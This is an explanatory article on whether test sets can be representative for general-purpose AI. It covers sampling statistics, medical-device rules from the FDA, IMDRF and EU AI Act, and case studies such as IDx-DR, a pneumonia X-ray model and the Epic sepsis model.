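# Can any test set be representative for a general-purpose AI model?

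## What does it mean for a test set to be representative?

A test set is a collection of cases used to measure how well a finished AI model performs. For a program that reads chest X-rays, the cases are X-rays whose diagnosis doctors have already settled. For a chatbot, they are questions or requests, together with some way of deciding whether each answer is acceptable. The developers keep these cases out of the model's training data, run the model on them and count the failures. People want to know how the model will do on new cases, so a test set is useful only so far as it can stand in for them. People call a test set representative when it can do this.

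Medical device regulators use the word "representative" in their requirements for AI products, most of which have had a single narrow task. A general-purpose model is an AI model, usually a language model, that people can use for many tasks its maker did not list in advance. The same model may draft a letter, explain a blood result and write software. Whether any test set can stand in for such varied use depends on the meaning of "representative", and the word has several, some of which conflict.

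### What a test score estimates

Call a single case x. Its loss, L(x), is 1 if the model fails on it and 0 if the model succeeds, though a finer scheme might charge more for a dangerous mistake than for a clumsy one. Let P(x) be the frequency with which x turns up in the use that matters. The model's average loss is then

R = Σ P(x) · L(x)

where Σ is the sum over all possible cases. P is the target distribution: the mix of cases, with their frequencies, about which the tester wants to learn something. A tester who draws cases at random from P and averages their losses gets an estimate of R, and the estimate tends to improve as the number of cases grows.

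A model's error rate, R, depends on both L and P. Only L depends on the model, and it also depends on whoever grades the answers. P describes the people who use the model and what they ask it to do. R is therefore undefined until someone specifies P, though people often speak of the error rate as a property of the model alone.

Suppose a health assistant answers medical questions from the public. Of these questions, 90% are routine, 9% are serious and 1% are emergencies. The assistant gets 2% of the routine questions wrong, 5% of the serious ones and 30% of the emergencies. Each of these classes is a stratum, a class of cases that the tester examines separately. A stratum's weight is its share in the overall score.

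| Kind of question (invented figures) | Share of use | Error rate | Points added to the average, weighted by use | Points added to the average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 2% | 1.80 | 0.67 |
| Serious | 9% | 5% | 0.45 | 1.67 |
| Emergency | 1% | 30% | 0.30 | 10.00 |
| Average error | | | 2.55% | 12.3% |

The same assistant, giving the same answers, has an average error of 2.55% on a test set that matches the pattern of use and 12.3% on one with equal numbers of each kind of request. Both figures are correct, and by weighting the kinds differently a tester could get any average from 2% to 30%.

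The weights can also determine which of two models looks better. Suppose an update cuts the error rate on emergencies from 30% to 15%, but errors on routine questions rise from 2% to 2.2%. Weighted by use, the average error rate rises from 2.55% to 2.58%, so the update looks slightly worse. With equal weights, the average falls from 12.3% to 7.4%. A company that counts complaints might reasonably keep the old version, while an ambulance service would choose the update.

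### How one word came to mean several things

Both of those test sets can fairly be called "representative" because of the word's history. In the nineteenth century, the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet described an "average man", a person with the average value of every characteristic. Investigators concluded from his work that they could study only typical people and ignore extreme ones, as Bethlehem recounts in *The rise of survey sampling* (2009). Anders Kiaer, the head of Norway's statistical bureau, broke with this idea in 1895. He wanted a miniature of the whole country, with its variety in the right proportions. For a survey on a planned pension and sickness insurance scheme, he sorted rural municipalities by their main industry, picked 13 of the 61 cities, and told his enumerators to visit rich and poor-looking houses as well as middle-class ones.

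Kiaer chose his places by judgement and could not calculate how far off his results might be. The English statistician Arthur Bowley preferred random selection, for which probability theory supplies a margin of error. Statisticians used both methods until 1934, when Jerzy Neyman showed with Italian census data that selection by judgement could give poor estimates. Chasalow and Levy (2021) argue in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that Neyman also made a less noticed change by applying the word "representative" to the method instead of the sample. A sample could then be out of proportion to the population and still come from a representative method, as long as the statistician knew each unit's chance of selection.

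In politics, a representative is a person who stands for others. The pollster George Gallup combined this sense with the statistical one in the 1930s, when he presented his samples to the American public as miniature electorates. By the time machine learning adopted the word, it implied both sound inference and fair inclusion. Chasalow and Levy find both in the field's current usage. Some researchers mean a sample in proportion to the population, while others mean equal numbers from each group of users, which usually requires sampling more from the smaller groups than their share of the population.

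In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued what writers meant when they called a sample representative. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) counts nine meanings in that work, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies six of them to AI. For the health assistant, these meanings lead to visibly different sets of questions.

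A miniature of 1,000 questions would hold 900 routine ones, 90 serious ones and 10 emergencies. A test set designed for coverage would instead include every kind of case that matters, whatever its frequency, and the set with equal numbers is one way to do this. A tester who wanted typical cases would choose the questions nearest the middle of each class, perhaps an ordinary query about a cold and a textbook heart attack. These would make a good demonstration but a weak test, since the assistant may well fail on the oddly worded and half-finished questions left out.

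The phrase "absence of selective forces" describes a procedure in which nothing about a question affects its chance of getting into the test set. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, points out that this procedure does not always produce a miniature of the population, with every kind of question in the same proportion. If 1% of questions are about emergencies, a random sample of 1,000 will contain ten of them on average, but four or sixteen would not be surprising.

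A small and lopsided set can also be good enough for a particular purpose, an idea that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trace to Kruskal and Mosteller's examples. If the maker claims that the assistant never tells a stroke patient to sleep it off, a single counterexample disproves the claim, whatever else is in the set. The same set can't show how well the assistant performs on average. Writers also use "representative" as bare acclaim, praising a dataset without giving grounds. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found an example at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, where a dataset drawn from Wikipedia passages was described by its creators as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

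Of the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in one track of that conference, 61% relied on the coverage sense of "representative" and 14% on the miniature sense (a paper could count under both). A survey statistician and an AI researcher may therefore both say that a dataset should be representative but mean different things.

The conflict between the two aims can be measured. For likeness to the population, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest, among other measures, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the sample and the population. For variety, they suggest entropy, −Σ s · log s, where s is the share of each class. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. If the assistant's three classes are ordered by severity, the set that matches use has a gap of zero but only about a third of the maximum entropy. The set with equal numbers of each class has the maximum entropy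 but a gap of 57 percentage points.

### Weights, and the source of the cases

A tester who knows the proportions doesn't have to make this choice. The solution is to give each unit a weight inversely proportional to its chance of inclusion, a method that dates from 1952 and, as de Waal and Scholtus (2023) remark, looks surprisingly simple in hindsight. In the set with equal numbers, each routine question then counts as 2.7 questions, each serious one as 0.27 and each emergency as 0.03, which brings the average error rate from 12.3% back to 2.55%. The same set of questions can therefore serve both aims, provided that somebody knows the shares are 90%, 9% and 1%. Without those shares, the tester can report an error rate for each kind of question but can't combine them into an overall rate.

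To learn the proportions, someone needs access to the cases. Deming's *Uncertainties in Statistical Data, and Their Relation to the Design and Management* (1961) distinguishes the universe, which is everything one wishes to study whether or not one can reach it, from the frame, which is the means of reaching it. In testing an AI model, the frame is the list or source from which the tester draws cases. The gap between the two consists of whatever is in the universe but not in the frame.

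Deming describes a member of a United Nations statistical commission who warned against random sampling because a random sample of Norwegian farms would give the wrong number of pigs when some pigs live in towns. Deming thought this confused sampling with the choice of frame, the list of units from which a sample is drawn. A complete count of the same farms would miss the same pigs, so the error came from the frame. Someone like the minister of agriculture has to decide whether to include pigs in towns. Once that is decided, statistical theory supports conclusions only about the frame, and conclusions beyond it require knowledge of pigs.

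The same holds for the assistant. If the frame contains only questions that people typed on the company's website, it leaves out the ones they asked aloud through a phone, and adding more website questions won't fill that gap. A narrow margin of error doesn't rule out this problem, because it measures only how much repeated samples from the same frame would differ.

### Why a very large sample can be worse than a small one

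In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* polled more than 10 million people about the presidential election. About 2.4 million replied, and from their answers the magazine forecast that Alf Landon would win with 57% of the vote. Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%. The usual textbook explanation is that the mailing lists favoured the well-off, though Zhao notes that at least one historian of the episode attributes the error to people not replying.

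Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how such a thing can happen. For any sample whatever, the gap between its average and the population's average is a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity across the population. The term ρ is the correlation between a unit's value and its presence in the sample. If people with one opinion are slightly more willing to answer a survey, ρ differs slightly from zero. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the sample was chosen.

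Random selection keeps ρ at around 1/√N in a population of N, which is why a good poll of a large country doesn't need more people than a poll of a small one. Meng compares this to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred well, a spoonful is enough for any size of pot. When units select themselves, ρ may not shrink as the population grows. If it doesn't, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with √N.

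Meng used a large survey of the 2016 American election to estimate ρ at about −0.005 for people's readiness to report a vote for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, had stated their preference with that correlation, their answers would be only as accurate as a random sample of roughly f / ((1 − f) · ρ²), or about 400 people. Treating the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would give a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, when a fair one would be about 5.

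The same arithmetic applies to the invented assistant. Suppose it receives 100 million questions a year, and a million of them reach the test set because users chose to rate the answers. People who get a bad answer often leave without rating it, so suppose also that failures reach the set at half the average rate. The measured error is then about 1.3% instead of 2.55%. The correlation between an answer being wrong and its question reaching the test set is only −0.008, yet because of it the million questions estimate the error rate only about as accurately as 150 random ones would.

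The million questions hold no direct information about how inclusion is related to failure, because every one of them was included. Weighting by known characteristics often reduces the error, but Meng doubts that it can bring ρ down to the level of a random sample, because the weights are uncertain. Collecting more data in the same way may even make the estimate less accurate. Schouten and colleagues describe a 1998 Dutch household survey in which a second month of interviews raised the response rate from 47% to 60%. Official registers showed that 12.1% of the people sampled received a social allowance, but the figure among respondents was 10.5% after the first month and 10.4% after the second. The share of respondents with a parent born abroad also moved further from the true figure.

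Having more data does help somewhat. Meng compares a survey of 1% of the population, with a 60% response rate, to self-reported records that cover 80% of the population. If selection affects the records no more than it affected the election data, the records are the better source. If they covered only 50%, he would no longer be confident of that. Either way, the comparison depends on a plausible value for ρ, which has to come from outside the data.

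### Three questions to put to the claim

Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone", and a reader should ask for three things to be added to it.

Anyone who calls a test set representative needs to say what target distribution it represents and what sampling frame they used to reach it. Machine learning practitioners usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets. Chasalow and Levy point out that the test set then represents that dataset, which may or may not resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. A good score shows that the model has done more than memorise its training examples, but the model may still have learned a pattern that holds only in that dataset.

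Whether a test set is representative depends on how the results will be used. Deming says the universe becomes clear only once someone has stated that use, and Meng likewise treats data quality as relative to a particular study. Someone staffing a complaints desk for the health assistant needs the 2.55% figure, while someone deciding whether the assistant should answer emergencies at all needs the 30% figure and could do without an average.

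A test set that is representative when it is collected may not stay that way. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and justified this with death rates from the 1870 census and other records. Activists replied that death rates recorded so soon after slavery could not represent a free future, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed. Chasalow and Levy use the case to separate two questions: whether the world has changed since the data was collected, and whether people should accept the past as a guide even if it hasn't. The first is already a problem for test sets. If emergencies rise from 1% to 3% of the invented assistant's questions and routine ones fall to 88%, its average error rises from 2.55% to 3.11%, even though the model hasn't changed.

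## What does medical device regulation ask of a test set?

A company that wants to sell a medical device has to declare its intended use: what the device does, for whom and in what setting. UK and EU law call this the "intended purpose". Regulators judge a test set against that declaration, so the company has to state its target distribution. A test set of X-rays from adults in hospital may be representative for one product but not for another that reads children's X-rays, even if both run the same software.

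### The wording of the rule

In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published ten principles for developers of medical AI. The third principle in the FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021) is that study participants and datasets should be "representative of the intended patient population". A sample of adequate size should sufficiently represent the patients' relevant characteristics, how people use the device and the measurements it receives, so that the results generalise reasonably to the population of interest. The FDA's edition gives age, sex, race and ethnicity as examples of relevant characteristics, and the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) adds gender.

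The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a wider group of national authorities, built on these principles in January 2025. The third principle in its *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) adds geographical location, medical condition and the environment where people will use the device. It also applies to the data companies use to monitor a device after release. The fourth principle is that test data should be independent of training data, with no hidden link through shared patients, hospitals or equipment. For riskier devices, the forum also expects more external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from a place or time that did not supply its training data.

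Neither group put a number on "sufficiently" or "adequate". Their wording also combines coverage with likeness to the population, two of the meanings of "representative" that Kruskal and Mosteller separated.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives much more detail about what a company should submit. The guidance, issued that January, is still a draft, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because the FDA uses "should" in its guidance to recommend something without requiring it. The agency has separately asked for comments on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

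The European Union has put the criterion into law. Article 10 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the data behind AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Many medical devices fall into this class, because it includes devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose, and as free of errors and as complete as possible. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, particularly regarding the people on whom the system will be used, though a company may combine several datasets to achieve this. (In the Act, "validation" data are for tuning a model during development. The FDA uses "validation" for the final demonstration that a device does its job.)

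Under Article 10, the data must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. For an app that examines moles, the geographical setting might affect the range of skin tones, and the behavioural setting might include patients photographing their own backs in a mirror. The functional setting would be different if the app only ranked patients for a dermatologist to see than if it told patients to stay at home.

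These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

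### From the intended use to the test set

The FDA's draft includes a hypothetical product that screens for "Disease X" and is intended for patients over 22. The software analyses ten seconds of a resting electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, from any of four compatible recorders. It reports to the clinician whether further evaluation is needed. Almost every decision about the test set follows from this description.

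The first step is to define the population. In this example it excludes 19-year-olds, although an older product accepts patients from age 18. The FDA wants to know the age, sex, race and ethnicity of the patients in the sample, what other illnesses they have, and how severe their disease is. A reviewer can compare these figures with what is known about the people who would be screened.

The share of patients who have the disease needs separate treatment. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the proportion of people without it whom the software clears. In the language of strata, these are the success rates in two separate classes of patient. The chance that a flagged patient really has the disease, called the positive predictive value, also depends on the disease's frequency, p:

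positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The invented product has a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 56%, which implies that about one in five people in its test had Disease X. In a clinic where only one patient in 50 has the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 9%, so about ten in eleven alarms would be false. A test set can therefore have a much higher prevalence of disease than the clinic, provided that the company reports sensitivity and specificity separately and somebody knows the clinic's prevalence. Differences in severity are harder to correct for. If the clinic's cases are milder than those in the test, sensitivity itself may fall, which is a good reason to ask about the spectrum of disease as well as the number of cases.

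The setting where a device will be used determines where its test cases should come from. The FDA generally considers a single site inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American clinics or health systems may be appropriate. It also suggests including different kinds of practice, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital. The test sites should generally differ from those that supplied the development data. If much of the data comes from abroad, the company should explain how patients and medical practice there compare with those in the United States. Three sites may be enough to expose a gross failure, but they provide little basis for estimating how much performance varies across thousands of hospitals.

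The intended use also specifies the equipment, which determines the form of the input, so the Disease X test set should include recordings from all four compatible recorders. Models can learn to recognise equipment instead of illness, for instance when every diseased patient in the training data was scanned on the same machine, or when doctors placed a ruler beside the melanomas they photographed. The FDA points out that this problem is very hard to detect when the test set has the same pattern, because the model's predictions look correct. Developers may clean up their training data but should process test data only in ways that match real use. If they removed every blurred recording by hand, the test would leave out recordings that the device will receive in practice.

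The test also needs a reference standard, the procedure that supplies the right answer for each case. The FDA describes it as the "best available representative truth". In the Disease X example, the right answers for training come from an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart. When clinicians decide the answers instead, the company should report how many took part, their qualifications, what information they had and how often they disagreed. Without a reference standard, the company cannot calculate the loss in each case, L(x), or the average error.

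Finally, the FDA wants companies to set acceptance criteria, the results that will count as success, before the study and justify them clinically. It recommends comparing the lower or upper limit of a confidence interval with the performance goal, because an estimate may meet the goal by chance. The goal and the desired precision determine how many patients the company needs. The IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from April, places the choice of metrics, thresholds and statistical methods in the planning stage, before the company has collected its data.

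A reviewer can then compare the test data with the intended use, without any theory of what "representative" means. The data have a gap if, for example, the intended use includes four recorders and the data come from two, or if it includes the elderly and nobody in the sample is over 70. The reviewer also checks performance in each subgroup separately, since a good overall result may hide a poor one. The FDA requires enough patients in a subgroup for statistical proof only if the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, it accepts "reasonable numbers".

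A company that finds a gap can collect more data or narrow its statement of use. The FDA notes that poor results in a subgroup may affect the scope of the intended use population. Where adequate representation isn't reasonably achievable, the IMDRF suggests telling users about the limitation and adding safeguards such as local testing or cautious labelling. The requirement that the sample fit the statement of use is workable in large part because the company can revise the statement to fit the sample.

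However, reviewers can compare only the characteristics that someone recorded, and the FDA accepts that some will be missing if the company explains why. An unrecorded characteristic may still produce Meng's correlation between a unit's value and its presence in the sample. For example, patients who agree to join a study may be easier to examine than those who refuse, even when the two groups match in age and sex.

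### How one device passed the test

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, and it can lead to blindness. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA authorised. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*.

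IDx-DR had a narrow intended use. It was meant to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, using one camera model, the Topcon NW400. The investigators enrolled 900 such people at ten primary care sites in the United States. Their median age was 59, and they ranged from 22 to 84. Of the participants, 47.5% were men, 28.6% were African American and 16.1% were Hispanic. The system's operators took a standard training course and photographed participants in the clinics, as they would in ordinary use.

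The investigators got their reference standard from a specialist centre in Wisconsin that grades retinal photographs for research. Photographers certified by the centre took wider, stereoscopic pictures of each participant's eyes, along with optical scans of the macula, the part of the retina responsible for sharp central vision. The centre's graders applied an established severity scale. A participant counted as having the disease if at least one eye reached a set level on the scale or had diabetic swelling of the macula. The graders thus had more information than the software and could catch disease that its simpler photographs might not show.

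The investigators could compare the software's answer with the reference standard for 819 people.

| Software's result | More than mild disease | No more than mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The sensitivity in this table is 173/198, or 87.4%, and the specificity is 556/621, or 89.5%. To obtain enough cases, the investigators had recruited some participants at higher risk. After correcting for this, they reported similar results, with a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

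The trial's estimates exceeded its goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The whole confidence interval for specificity is above its goal, but the interval for sensitivity extends about three points below 85%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the goal. A regulator that wanted the whole interval above 85% would have needed a larger trial or a better device. Whether the estimate or the whole interval must exceed the goal has to be decided before the trial, because afterwards each side has a reason to prefer the rule that suits it.

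The software gave no answer for 33 (3.9%) of the 852 participants with a complete reference result because their photographs were not good enough, and the 87% sensitivity excludes them. In its 2025 draft, the FDA illustrates the danger with two imaginary phone apps that detect skin disease using the same diagnostic model. One app rejects more photographs as low quality and appears more accurate because many of those photographs were simply difficult. The agency recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected case as a failure.

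In the worst case, all 33 people had the disease, and counting them as missed would lower IDx-DR's sensitivity to 173/231, or 75%. If they had the disease about as often as everyone else, around eight would have been ill and the sensitivity would be about 84%. An unreadable photograph is less dangerous than false reassurance, because the clinic knows it has no answer and can send the patient to a specialist. Anyone planning a screening programme would still need to know how many such patients to expect.

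The trial provides strong evidence for the intended use because it took place in the right kind of clinic, with the right camera and a reference standard better than the device. It provides little evidence about how the device would perform with a different camera or on people who already know they have retinopathy. The ten sites that agreed to join may also differ from the rest of American primary care.

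### Assumptions behind the criterion

The regulator could use the trial to answer its question because five assumptions held for IDx-DR. The IMDRF conceded in 2025 that generative AI may pose "a more fundamental challenge" to demonstrating a device's performance, and stating these assumptions makes it easier to see where the difficulty lies.

1. The device has one task. IDx-DR answers a single question about each patient, so one pair of error rates describes most of what matters. Two devices built on the same model may need different tests if they present its output differently, as with a thermometer that displays a temperature and another that displays only "fever" or "no fever".

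2. The input is bounded. Every case is a set of retinal photographs from a known camera, and the software can reject those it can't read. The photographs vary in many ways, but the developers can name the main ones and look for examples of each.

3. Somebody can count the population. Health surveys and medical records show roughly how many adults have diabetes and how old they are, and primary care clinics provide a sampling frame. A reviewer can therefore compare the sample with something outside it.

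4. Each case has a right answer that experts can establish independently of the device. They may disagree about borderline eyes, but the investigators can measure the disagreement and the regulator can decide whether it is tolerable.

5. The version that people use is the version that passed the test. The FDA asks companies to report any differences between the two and assess their effect. It also has a procedure for planned updates, set out in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), under which a company describes its intended changes and gets them authorised in advance. That works when the company controls the changes. When a device relies on another company's general-purpose model, the IMDRF lists changes to that model among the risks, because they may make the device perform worse.

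## How well have representative test sets predicted the performance of narrow medical AI?

Good test results have often failed to predict how narrow medical tools perform in new hospitals, even though most of these tools come close to satisfying the five assumptions behind the regulators' criterion. Independent researchers have repeatedly measured lower accuracy than developers reported. The reasons include the choice of patients, the definition of the disease and the routines of the hospitals that supplied the data, and some of these problems long predate AI.

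### The very sick and the very well

A new blood test for cancer is easiest to try on patients in a cancer ward and on healthy volunteers. Ward patients often have advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so the study will tend to overstate sensitivity. The volunteers have few of the other illnesses that cause false alarms, so the study will tend to overstate specificity too. A doctor using the test may need to tell early cancer from an inflamed bowel, which is harder.

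Epidemiologists call this the spectrum effect, after a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein on the range, or spectrum, of patients in studies of diagnostic tests. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought that studying a broader range of patients, and diagnosing them independently of the test, might have prevented the excitement and later disappointment over two blood tests, carcinoembryonic antigen for bowel cancer and nitro-blue tetrazolium for bacterial infection.

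The effect comes from differences in the mix of early and advanced cases. Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones. If 80% of the diseased people in a study have advanced disease, the test's sensitivity is 88%. In a clinic where only 20% do, it falls to 67%. Reweighting can correct this only if researchers have recorded how severe each case was and know the mix in the clinic.

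Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, estimated how much such choices matter. They compared 218 evaluations of tests, from 184 studies, by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 9 ÷ (1/9), or 81. In case-control studies, which recruit diseased patients and controls separately, the ratio was 3.0 times as high as in studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). An inflation of that size would make a test with 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity appear to have 90% for both.

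Only 15 of the 218 evaluations met all eight quality criteria that Lijmer and colleagues applied. Their comparison was observational, so the case-control studies may also have differed from the others in ways besides their design. However, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* later found consistent evidence that case-control designs and disease severity both affect measured accuracy.

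Accuracy can also vary between groups of patients within one clinic. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) gives the example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease. A positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but by only 3.8 in people with higher pressure. If someone's chance of disease was 20% before the test, a positive result would raise it to 81% in the first group and 49% in the second.

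### How common the disease is

As with the invented software for Disease X, a positive result is less likely to be correct where prevalence is low. If a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to 1,000 patients, half of whom are ill, it correctly flags 450 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 50 of the healthy ones, so 90% of its positive results are correct. If 2% are ill, it correctly flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so about 16% of its positive results are correct.

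Correcting for prevalence alone is simple, but prevalence and severity tend to change together, since patients at a specialist hospital are more likely to have the disease, and to have it severely, than a family doctor's patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of prevalence. If prevalence differed by 30 points between two hospitals, specificity would differ by 3 to 15 points.

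### An X-ray model that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well an X-ray model works at institutions other than those that supplied its training images. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They reproduced a well-known neural network for reading chest X-rays and trained versions of it on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images and both together. They tested the network on patients whose images were not used in training.

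They scored each version by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The version trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. The first figure came from a random part of the same data, which is a representative test set in the usual machine-learning sense. It also overstated how well the model did within each hospital, where the AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 for NIH patients.

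Combining the two sets raised the score because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images showed signs of it, than at the NIH, where 1.2% did. Most of the patients with pneumonia in the combined set therefore came from Mount Sinai and most of those without it from the NIH, so a model could rank many pairs correctly just by detecting which hospital each image came from. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A second network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital. It used features from across the image, including a metal token that technicians put in the corner to mark left and right.

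To check that the model was exploiting this difference, they built five training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but a different split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in the data, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
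| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The version with the worst internal score did best in Indiana. A developer who chose among the five versions by internal score would have picked the one that generalised least well.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and the interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Some of the drop may also reflect differences in labelling, since X-rays from Mount Sinai were labelled positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues found no significant difference in performance in two of the five comparisons between a model's own hospitals and another hospital.

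Lower prevalence in Indiana also reduced the share of flagged images that showed pneumonia, as the arithmetic predicts. With each version's threshold set to catch 95% of cases, 48% of the images flagged at Mount Sinai by the version trained there showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% in Indiana. The model's specificity was also lower in Indiana, but even at its Mount Sinai specificity, the figure there would have been about 2%.

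Testing in a second hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and in one widely used public dataset, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had one, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026). A model might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues point out that because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, such a model could score well in external tests and still miss the untreated patients in the emergency department who most need the diagnosis.

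### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a medical record software company, released a model to predict sepsis from patients' records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it raised an alarm in 18% of stays but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about one alarm in eight was correct.

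Much of the gap may come from differing definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated them from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to the official ones and discarded scores generated after the intervention. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. The hospital and the definition both changed, so this study can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

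Epic disputed the threshold, arguing in a statement quoted by Healthcare IT News in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher one, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. That is a fair point about the number of alarms, but a higher threshold would not change the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC covers all thresholds.

Later evaluations were mostly consistent with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 from a total cohort of 922,754. Individual results varied widely, however, from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

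Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

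| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the model performed about as well as its developer had reported. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own three sites, and the AUC matched or exceeded that range at three of the four systems. The second version also outperformed the first everywhere. But a hospital can't choose an alert threshold from the AUC alone. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

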